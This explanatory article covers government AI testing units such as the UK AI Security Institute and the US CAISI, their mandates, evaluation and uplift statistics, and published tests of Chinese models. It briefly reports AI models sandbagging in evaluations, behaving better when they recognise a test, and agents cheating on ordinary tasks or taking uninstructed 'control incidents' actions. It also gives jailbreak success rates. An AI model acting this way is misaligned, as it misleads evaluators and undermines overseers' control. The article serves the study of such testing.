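# Government AI Model Testing Units: Their Mandates, the Pauses Imposed on Them, and National Security

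## What a government AI testing unit does

A government AI testing unit is a public body that measures what artificial intelligence models can do and how well their built-in protections hold. It mainly tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, often before their public release. Britain set up the first unit, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in 2023, and others followed. An international network of these institutes has ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

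The American unit is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's standards agency. Since autumn 2026 its official name has included "super intelligence", or "SI", which US agencies now use instead of "AI". The titles of its newer documents also use the new term.

These units produce measurements, and someone else, usually a minister, a security agency or the developer, decides whether to act on them.

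### Why governments run their own tests

Developers test their models before release, and private evaluators test them too. The security company Gray Swan, for example, publishes reports on 78 model releases in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Governments pay for their own tests partly because they have information that developers and private evaluators lack.

To judge whether a model's fluent answer about making a nerve agent would bring anyone closer to a weapon, testers need to know which steps are hard in practice, and states keep much of that knowledge classified. A company can hire good chemists, but it normally cannot read intelligence files on what a particular group tried and where the attempt failed. Classified knowledge also matters for cyberattacks, since an intelligence agency may know that a hostile state is already exploiting a software flaw that a model has just found.

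A government testing unit is also more independent than a developer. A developer that discovers a danger a week before launch could lose a lot of money by taking it seriously. The unit has no such financial stake, and it can run the same test on rival companies' models. Its independence is limited where access is voluntary, because it needs the developer's goodwill to see the next model and so has a reason to be lenient about the current one.

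Governments also need advice from their own staff. UK AISI describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, and a minister has few other ways to check a company's claim that a new model is safe. The advice can cover routine matters such as procurement. NIST's list of CAISI's work includes a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation when federal bodies buy AI.

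### The course of an evaluation

Pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model before its public release, starts with an agreement between the unit and the developer. The agreement is voluntary where no law obliges the developer to hand over an unreleased model, as with those CAISI has signed with several American companies. The two sides must agree on how long the testers have, how they access the model, what they may record and who sees the results first. Both the developer's model and the testers' questions have to be kept secret. In March 2026 NIST announced a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, to use its software for evaluations that meet the security needs of both developers and data owners.

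Testers need more than access to a model, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. If they have only four days and the wrong version of the model, they may learn very little.

Which version a unit tests matters because a public model refuses many dangerous requests. Tests on that model alone show how it behaves today, but not what it could do for someone who found a way past the refusals. Units therefore also want a version with reduced safeguards, meaning less of the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Such versions need careful handling, and US agencies give special attention to them and to unreleased models in their guidance on incidents during training and evaluation, according to ISSSource's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026). The developer may also go on training the model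 after the testers have finished, and then release a version that nobody outside the company has measured.

Next the unit chooses a threat, since even UK AISI, which is large for a body of this kind with more than 100 technical staff, cannot test everything. A useful choice is narrower than "chemical weapons" and specifies who the attacker is, what they already know, and where their work would normally stall. The testers then write tasks, preferably harmless in themselves, that stand in for the difficult steps.

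Testers may use software to ask the model hundreds of written questions, let it act in a simulated computer network, have experts try to talk it into misbehaving, or watch volunteers attempt a task with its help. In each case, they must work hard to get the model's best performance by giving it suitable tools and enough time. A poor score may only mean that they did this badly, or that the model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

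Testers also need a baseline to interpret a score. If a model answers 60% of a set of virology questions correctly, an official cannot tell whether to worry without knowing how an expert, a student with a search engine, or last year's model would have done. In its list of open questions about AI measurement, NIST says that many evaluations lack relevant human or other non-AI baselines and that some presentations of benchmark results leave out error bars.

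The testers normally give their findings to the developer early enough for it to act on them. The company can fix a weak filter or point out that the testers had a setting wrong. Ministers or security agencies may receive a fuller version of the findings.

The last step is deciding whether to publish the results. Publishing them lets outside researchers look for mistakes and gives customers information to base decisions on, but it can also show attackers a model's weaknesses. A unit can instead publish scores without the test questions, or a summary without the scores, and it matters a good deal who makes that choice.

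### Capability, safeguards and tendencies

The word "safety test" covers three quite different measurements.

A capability test measures what a model can do when it complies fully with a request, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software or planning a chemical synthesis. The version with reduced safeguards suits this test because refusals would interfere with the measurement.

A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get dangerous help from the public version of a model. Testers write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its own restrictions, and count how often they work. Gray Swan puts the chance that a single attempt succeeds against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon at 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the chemical figure is 1.4%. Attackers can try more than once. If attempts were independent, which is a simplification,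 an attacker who made twenty would have about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once at a rate of 5.7%, and about a 25% chance at a rate of 1.4%.

Tests of tendencies measure whether a model deceives its user, cheats on a task or gets around a restriction when nobody has asked it to cause harm. Gray Swan's version measures how often an AI agent, a model that takes actions by itself, cheats to complete an ordinary job. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, calls the serious cases "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls.

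Tendencies are the hardest of these to measure. A chemistry answer can be marked right or wrong, but a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. Testers would like to examine the model's written reasoning or internal activity as well as its behaviour. According to NIST, it is an open question when this gives a more reliable measurement.

A good result on one kind of test is weak evidence of how a model will do on the others. A very capable model may have strong safeguards and behave honestly, while a weak model with no safeguards may be harmless because it lacks dangerous capabilities. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, and a user with some skill can remove its safeguards, so only the capability result counts for much.

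### Uplift and its statistics

Officials usually want to know a model's uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. Automated question sets cannot measure this directly. CAISI's draft guidance on them, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers structured tasks with checkable answers. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, CAISI warns in the guidance that such tests work less well when a human is part of what is being measured. An uplift study therefore needs volunteers, whom researchers randomly assign to work with or without the model, as in a drug trial.

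In a hypothetical test, a unit gives 200 people with no relevant training a harmless laboratory-planning task that resembles a dangerous one. Of the 100 who have only a search engine, 40 succeed, compared with 55 of the 100 who also have the model. The model's uplift is 15 percentage points.

Another 200 volunteers would have given a somewhat different answer, so the unit has to attach a margin. For two groups with success rates p₁ and p₂ and sizes n₁ and n₂, the standard error of the difference is

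√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

which here is √(0.0024 + 0.002475), or about 7 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives the usual 95% interval, from about 1 point to about 29.

An official who reads this can conclude that the model probably helped these people with this task, since the low end of the interval is just above zero. How much it helped is unclear, because the data are consistent with both an uplift of 2 points, which might justify only another look, and an uplift of 28, which might justify delaying a release. More volunteers would narrow the range, but slowly. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 8 to 22 points. With 40 in each, it would run from about −7 to 37, and the unit could not rule out that the model made no difference or even hindered people.

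The figure does not measure the risk of an attack either. That risk also depends on how many people want to carry one out, whether they can get the materials, and the steps the task left out.

Methods for evaluating uplift are still unsettled. On 24 November 2026, NIST opened the first public draft of SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, for comment until 22 February 2027 (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Until a final version appears, two testing units can report "uplift" and mean rather different things by it.

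Much of the difference lies in the control group. Almost everyone now has access to some AI, and a volunteer told to use only a search engine will often get an AI-written answer from it. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing a new model with an older one. METR, a non-profit evaluator, did so in a pilot outside the weapons field, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active work to make the same piece of model-training code run faster. Those with Fable 5 took roughly 4.4 hours to reach the performance that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Officials can use such a comparison to see what a new model adds to the tools people already have, which is what matters when they are deciding on one release. The comparison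 doesn't measure how much danger the older model had already brought.

Uplift results also become outdated as models improve. In a 2025 laboratory trial by the organisation Active Site, language models failed to uplift novices. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice. Newer models did better on the same points. Hands-on skill may be a barrier that chatbots can't lower, but part of the barrier in this trial was the quality of mid-2025 models, which has since improved. A unit that had published the original result as a general finding about AI and biology would have needed to withdraw it within about a year.

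### What a benchmark score means

Uplift studies are slow and expensive, so most of what testing units publish relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST issued as AI 800-3, addresses a statistical problem with benchmarks. According to Executive Gov's summary of the paper, the usual practice depends on unstated assumptions, mixes up different measures of performance, or fails to quantify uncertainty properly.

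Benchmark accuracy is sometimes confused with generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the share of a benchmark's questions that a model gets right, while generalised accuracy is the share it would get right across all the similar questions that the benchmark's writers might have used. Officials nearly always care about generalised accuracy, because attackers won't limit themselves to the benchmark's questions.

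Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy need different margins of error. Models give varying answers to the same question, so a tester can measure benchmark accuracy more precisely by asking every question many times. Repetition does not do the same for generalised accuracy, because the chosen questions may happen to be easy. If a model scores 50% on questions sampled at random from a larger pool, the 95% margin for generalised accuracy is about 13 points either way with 60 questions and about 4 with 600. A tester who runs 60 questions a hundred times each can report a tiny margin, but it applies only to benchmark accuracy.

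Keller and colleagues propose that evaluators write down an explicit statistical model, in their case a generalised linear mixed model. In its simplest form this sets

log[ p / (1 − p) ] = a − d

where p is the chance of a right answer, a is the AI model's ability and d is the difficulty of the question, which varies from question to question. Fitting it to the results gives an estimate of ability with a suitable margin. It also gives a difficulty for each question and a breakdown of where the variation in scores comes from. The price is that the evaluator has to commit to assumptions, for example about how difficulty is distributed, and these may be wrong. At least a reader can then see them and argue.

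Knowing how difficult each question is helps show where models are improving. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied a related technique, item response theory, to biology tests and found that many of the tasks no longer distinguish between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risk. An overall average would have obscured this because the easy questions raise every model's score by the same amount.

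In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) reviews how far biosecurity evaluations are from estimating real-world risk. Better statistics can narrow the margin of error around a benchmark score, but they do not close that gap.

### DualChem, a test from October 2026

DualChem, for example, is a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI built with CAISI and published on 28 October 2026. The two had signed a research agreement in February 2025, about twenty months earlier. Scale asked which area of national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

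The benchmark has 600 questions on topics such as molecular design, synthesis and purification. Chemistry experts wrote them, and evaluators with doctoral-level expertise reviewed them. Government specialists advised on the scope and how to classify the questions. All the questions are "dual-use", meaning that a graduate student with a failed experiment might ask the same thing as somebody making a weapon.

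*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports results for more than 30 models, which answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average. The best model answered about 67% correctly. In Scale's tests of people, participants with a bachelor's degree in chemistry scored about 32% by themselves and about 48% with a model's help, an uplift of 16 points.

That is a substantial effect, with some reservations. The announcement gives neither the number of participants nor an uncertainty interval, and the invented example above shows that a 15-point difference is hard to interpret without them. The participants were chemistry graduates, so the figure does not apply to people with no training. They also answered questions rather than handling chemicals.

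The findings on safeguards are harder to interpret. Models often identified a question as potentially dual-use and then answered it anyway, and across models the link between spotting a risk and refusing was weak. This is not necessarily a fault, because the questions are ambiguous by design and a model that refused them all would be useless to honest chemists. But Sehwag told FedScoop that the researchers had expected refusals to rise with a question's risk and fall with its benefit, and did not find that pattern. The models' ratings of severity also agreed only weakly with those of experts. So the models either were not weighing risk against scientific benefit or were doing it badly.

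Scale keeps the questions private. Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they learn the test itself and score well without the underlying skill. Gray Swan withholds its questions for the same reason. Outsiders can read the scores but cannot rerun the test or check the quality of the questions. Fenkell also said that Scale could build such tests repeatedly in any domain the government cares about, though the company has a commercial interest in that work. He left policy decisions to the government.

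### Mandates and how to restrain a unit

A mandate is the formal statement of what a public body is for, what it may do and whom it answers to. It can be set out in a statute, an executive order or a minister's letter. A minister can replace a letter quickly, without the legislative vote needed to change a statute.

The mandate is only part of the story, since a government can leave every word of it in place and still stop a unit from doing much. It has at least six ways of doing so:

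- It can cut the budget, or leave it uncertain from year to year. Testing needs computing power as well as salaries, and a unit that cannot pay for long runs will underestimate what models can do.
- It can lose the staff, whether by dismissing them, freezing recruitment or paying so little that they leave. The people who can do this work can also get jobs at the companies they test.
- It can replace the head of the unit, or leave the post empty, so that nobody has the standing to sign an agreement with a developer or to object to an instruction.
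- It can withhold permission to publish. The testing then goes on and officials may still read the results, but outsiders can no longer tell whether the unit found anything or whether anyone listened.
- It can change the reporting line. A unit that answers to a science ministry and one that answers to a security agency may run the same test and put different things in the summary.
- It can move the unit out of the decision. If ministers settle the terms of a release before the results arrive, or ask another body for advice, the unit can be well funded, fully staffed and beside the point.

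A government may have good reasons for some of these steps, such as moving a unit closer to its security agencies or holding back a particular result. Some steps are also more visible than others. A budget cut appears in public accounts, whereas a unit's absence from a meeting may never become public.

### National-security testing and public safety evaluation

National-security testing informs the state's own decisions about hostile governments, terrorists and critical systems. In a public safety evaluation, the unit publishes its method and results so that outsiders can check and use them. The same staff may do both, sometimes with the same model in the same week.

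The threats that security agencies and public evaluators study overlap heavily. Both cover chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, which concern armies and hospitals alike. Security agencies also want to know what a rival state's models can do, and whether a model could help their own operations. Public evaluators also study harms that few intelligence officers would spend time on. UK AISI, for instance, has published a large study of how conversational AI persuades people.

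A classified assessment goes to a small number of people with clearances who can act on it directly, while a public one goes to hospitals, software companies, foreign governments, rival developers and academics, most of whom have no other source of independent information. The October 2026 guidance on AI incidents, which CAISI wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, lists "Notify Government" and "Share Information Publicly" as separate practices. The guidance is unclassified and can be shared freely, so a security agency's involvement does not by itself make the work secret.

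Testers who are allowed to use classified material can build a task around what a known group is attempting, and they can describe a dangerous result in full. But secrecy also makes their mistakes harder to catch. If a classified test has a poor control group, or a margin of error calculated for the wrong kind of accuracy, only a few cleared colleagues can notice, and they may not be statisticians.

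Scale and Gray Swan publish scores but withhold the questions, which avoids only some of this conflict. A table showing which models most readily comply with requests about chemical weapons helps attackers choose a model, as well as hospitals and ministries deciding what to buy.

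## How the US AI Safety Institute became a standards and innovation centre, 2023 to 2025

The Commerce Department, not Congress, created the American testing unit. The department announced it as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, in the same week that President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. In June 2025 a new Commerce Secretary renamed the institute and changed its mission, again by announcement.

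Two parts of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), mattered for testing. Section 4.1 did not name an institute, but it gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its flaws, and to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Section 4.2 told the Commerce Secretary to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans, how they protected the finished models from theft, and the results of their own red-teaming. Until the department set its own threshold, this duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for one trained mainly on biological sequences. Section 4.2 did not require developers to hand over a model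 for testing.

The Department of Commerce (2023) gave the new institute the job of evaluating the most advanced AI models. It would also develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, provide environments where researchers could study emerging risks, and work with similar institutes in allied countries.

### A host with no power to regulate

NIST began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and is best known for the physical sciences, but it already had experience relevant to AI testing. It had worked on speech recognition since the 1990s and had studied bias in facial recognition for decades, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024). *Intersections of AI Work at NIST* (Locascio, 2024) lists five products that the agency had delivered by October 2024 in response to Biden's order, including guidelines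 on preventing the misuse of powerful models and Dioptra, free software for testing how AI systems respond to attacks.

NIST's standards are voluntary, and it cannot fine a developer or block a release. This made it easy for companies to work with. Groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others pressed Congress to fund the institute and make it permanent. Their support is weak evidence of the quality of its work, since a large developer has good reason to prefer a federal tester that cannot penalise it. But NIST also had supporters in both parties. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, thought it might be one of the more efficient ways to provide technical services across government.

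The institute could therefore test only what developers agreed to show it, and it had no public agreement with any of them until 29 August 2024, when it announced memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. The memoranda gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In return, the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

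Biden defined the role more fully that October in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The institute became the government's primary point of contact with private developers for voluntary testing. It was to lead unclassified tests of models before their release, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy", which broadly means a model's capacity to act without human direction. Where appropriate, it was also to test for risks to civil rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

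Other agencies were given the classified testing. The Energy Department covered nuclear risks, and the NSA had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of what models could contribute to cyberattacks. Agencies were to share their results with the institute within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. The split between a civilian unit that tests openly and security agencies that test in secret, which officials fought over in 2026, therefore dates from the Biden administration.

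In November 2024 the institute set up and chaired a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). Its first members were the Defence Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to develop tests together and to run joint risk assessments on subjects ranging from pathogens to conventional military capabilities. A standards agency employs few experts on weapons programmes, and TRAINS gave the institute access to those at other agencies. The taskforce continued after the administration that created it left office, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

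### The joint test of OpenAI's o1

The American and British institutes published two joint pre-deployment tests in late 2024. The second was of OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had the findings before it released the model on 5 December, but NIST did not publish *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* until 18 December.

Each institute ran its own tests, and both compared o1 with four earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They asked o1 questions with known answers, gave it tasks as an agent with software tools, and had experts watch it work. NSA and CISA specialists helped the US institute with the cyber tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

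| Test | Institute | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level cybersecurity tasks | UK | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human result) | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering tasks | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning tasks | UK | 57% | 58% |

The two cybersecurity results point in opposite directions. In the American test, o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges and the next-best model solved 14. If the challenges were a random sample of similar problems, the 95% margin around o1's score would be about 15 percentage points either way, so its ten-point lead is weak evidence that it was the better hacker. A narrower but more informative finding is that o1 solved three cryptography challenges that none of the other models could.

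The low British scores are also hard to interpret because the version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The testers adapted their software to help it recover from errors, but a version better optimised for tools might have done better on many of the tests. In biology, o1 was roughly level with the best of the other models on multiple-choice research questions and improved when the US institute gave it bioinformatics software. The British institute did not publish its biology findings.

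The earlier joint test, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also covered safeguards. The Americans tried jailbreaks that were already public, and most worked, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Both models are long obsolete. For the institute, the exercise showed that two governments could test an unreleased model and get their findings to its developer in time, without a law requiring anyone to take part.

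### From repeal to reprieve

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the legal notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* record. The revocation removed the basis for compulsory reporting but did not abolish the institute. Another order, printed in the Federal Register (2025) at the end of the month, put the institute's position in doubt. In it, Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American AI "dominance". The review also covered the 2024 memorandum, because Biden had issued it to carry out a section of the revoked order.

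Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in early February (Insurance Journal, 2025). Laurie Locascio had already stepped down as director of NIST, so neither body had a permanent leader to argue for it.

A few days later Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation to an international AI summit in Paris. None of the institute's technical staff went with him, according to three unnamed sources in Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025). The Deccan Herald's version of the story says some of the institute's representatives had been due to attend, but the government cancelled their trips. At the summit, Vance called for less regulation. Within days, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute.

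On 19 February Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts were part of DOGE, the cost-cutting drive led by Elon Musk, and targeted people on probation, which in US agencies usually means the first year in a job. Most of the institute's staff were that new, so it could have lost most of its people without anyone deciding to close it. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, thought the institute "effectively done for". Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argued that the cuts would save a trivial amount and do immense harm to national security. Howard Lutnick, the incoming Commerce Secretary, had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing and called for a "light-touch" approach based on standards.

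In March, Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* attributed the institute's survival to resistance in Congress, support from the technology industry and the staff's technical expertise. It also reported that Musk's own AI company, xAI, had signed an unannounced testing memorandum with the institute under Biden. Some former officials took the memorandum as a good sign for the institute, although it also meant that Musk, who was directing the cuts, had a business relationship with one of their possible targets. Testing had continued, and when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet early that year, it mentioned pre-deployment testing with both the American and British institutes.

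### The missions compared

The administration first considered a new name that kept the word "Safety". According to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, an early draft of the press release left the institute with largely the same responsibilities. On 3 June 2025, Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name without "Safety". The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives the centre's full mission, which the table lists alongside the institute's tasks from 2023 and 2024.

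| Subject | 2023–2024 | June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with developers | Government's primary contact for voluntary testing | Industry's primary contact for testing and research | Kept |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Kept |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Unclassified tests before release | Unclassified tests, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" | Kept, with a new qualifier |
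| System autonomy | On the list of risks to test | Not mentioned | Dropped from the text |
| Civil rights, privacy, discrimination | Tests "as appropriate" | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Authenticating AI-generated content | Develop standards | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Foreign models | No specific task | Assess rivals' capabilities, hidden backdoors and foreign influence | Added |
| Work abroad | Align with allied institutes | Oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation; secure US dominance of standards | Reversed in tone |

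Biden's memorandum had assigned the role of contact point before 2025. Lutnick's version is somewhat broader, since it includes research on "harnessing" commercial AI as well as testing it.

The phrase "demonstrable risks" is harder to assess. The statement's three examples (cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons) were all on Biden's list, so the phrase added no new subject. It favours dangers that a tester can show today over those that researchers expect from later models. That is a sensible rule for a small unit that has to defend its findings, but it could leave the government late to notice a new kind of danger. System autonomy was the most likely to be neglected. However, the three examples were not exhaustive, and the guidance on AI incidents that the centre wrote with the NSA and CISA in October 2026 covers "control incidents", which are failures of this kind.

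The main addition was the work on foreign models. Biden's memorandum had focused on the misuse of American models and foreign theft of American technology. Lutnick also wanted to know how good rival countries' models were, who was adopting them, and whether they contained backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to gain access or control).

### Lutnick's case and the replies to it

The institute had never regulated anyone, so Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" describes it poorly. Biden's order gives his argument more support, because it required developers of the largest models to report how they performed in red-teaming based on NIST's guidance, which was otherwise voluntary. But Trump had revoked that order more than four months earlier. The charge of censorship probably refers to the tasks on discrimination and AI-generated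 content, which some Republicans saw as a way of policing speech. The policy researcher Dean Ball wrote in November 2024 that many in the party regarded AI safety as a progressive cause. He also expected a Republican administration to allow more focused work on major AI risks than a Democratic one could, and the June mission largely fits that forecast.

The day after the announcement, Carvao (2025) pointed to a contradiction in Lutnick's statement, which said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" but also that the centre would keep their systems secure to national-security standards. A standard that never limits anyone does nothing for security. The two claims are compatible only if the standards stay voluntary, as NIST's always had been.

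Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit whose president had called the February cuts "a gift to China", welcomed the change. In a statement that MacKenzie published in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the group treated the change as the core mission continuing under a new name.

### How far the work changed

Most of the evidence supports that reading. CAISI stayed inside NIST, kept the chair of TRAINS and continued working with the British. In slides from March, NIST (2026) described it as the central hub for model testing across government, with memoranda covering frontier developers and Britain's institute, and research agreements with METR, RAND and others. The civil-rights tasks were dropped from the mission, but the centre had barely begun that work, since neither of the joint tests of 2024 had measured discrimination or privacy. The change affected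 the testers less than it affected people who had hoped for public tests of those harms.

America's AI Action Plan, which the January order had called for within 180 days, was published in July 2025 and confirmed the centre's role. In the plan, according to NIST, Trump tasked CAISI with collaborating with leading American developers. The plan also called for evaluations of foreign models, national-security assessments and biosecurity measures, according to *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. All of these overlap with the June mission. The centre therefore came out of the review with more to do, although in February the review had threatened its work.

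The institute's public work changed most. The model tests it published in 2024 were of American systems and were done before release, with the developers' help. Since the renaming, NIST has listed at least four evaluations of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. Z.ai's models, and at least one of DeepSeek's, were open-weight, so CAISI could test them without the companies' permission.

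## The US centre's published tests of Chinese models

The AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish its evaluations of Chinese frontier models. CAISI published the first report, on three DeepSeek models, on 30 September 2025. It published further reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July and GLM-5.3 in September. The last two came out after the June 2026 instruction to stop publishing model assessments. CAISI also tested two models from Moonshot AI.

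The first three reports cover different ground:

| Models tested | Main American models compared | Capability | Cost | Hijacking and misuse | Political content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Yes | No | Yes | No |

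The report on GLM-5.3 is about cyber capabilities.

### American against Chinese, closed against open

In 2025 CAISI tested the DeepSeek and American models on 19 benchmarks, some public and some built with universities and other federal agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every performance test. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

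This comparison mixes two differences, because DeepSeek's models were both Chinese and open-weight, while the strongest American ones were closed. OpenAI's gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, helps to separate the two. In a table that CAISI published that December with its test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, GPT-5 solved 73.5% of the hacking challenges in Cybench, gpt-oss solved 49.5% and DeepSeek's V3.1 solved 40.0%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, V3.1 was ahead of gpt-oss, by 54.8% to 42.6%. A good part of the gap was therefore between closed and open models.

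### How CAISI turns scores into months

By 2026 CAISI was summarising each model's position as the number of months it lagged behind the American frontier. It estimates this lag using item response theory, with the same formula as the simplest version of Keller and colleagues' proposal, in which the odds of success depend on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. For the V4 Pro report, CAISI fitted the formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and scaled the ability scores so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

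On that scale, CAISI (2026) put V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of succeeding at a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of success, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance. The raw scores look closer (44% against 78% on one programming test) because any benchmark includes tasks that are too easy or too hard for both models.

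CAISI converts points into months by finding when an American model first reached the Chinese model's level. V4 Pro came out in April 2026 and performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, so it was about eight months behind. CAISI also draws a straight line through each country's successive best models, and the American line runs roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

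If the American frontier rose from about 800 points to 1,260 in those eight months, it gained about 57 points a month. CAISI's 95% margin for V4 Pro is 28 points either way, or roughly half a month of progress at that rate.

The choice of benchmarks matters far more than that margin. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked them because V4 Pro did badly on them. That is an advantage over a developer's figures, but CAISI's set may still not have been a good one.

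### The tests that produce the gap

The scores from the V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 reports can go in one table. The GLM-5.2 figures come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Benchmark | Access | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 32% | 39% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | Private | 44% | 42% | 60% | 78% |
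| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 46% | – | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | Public | 74% | 75% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Public | 74% | 75% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Public | 90% | 91% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 99% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 98% | 94% | 99% |

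V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on the first three benchmarks. It leads on four of the other six and is no more than five points behind on the remaining two. Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from the first three, two of which are not fully public.

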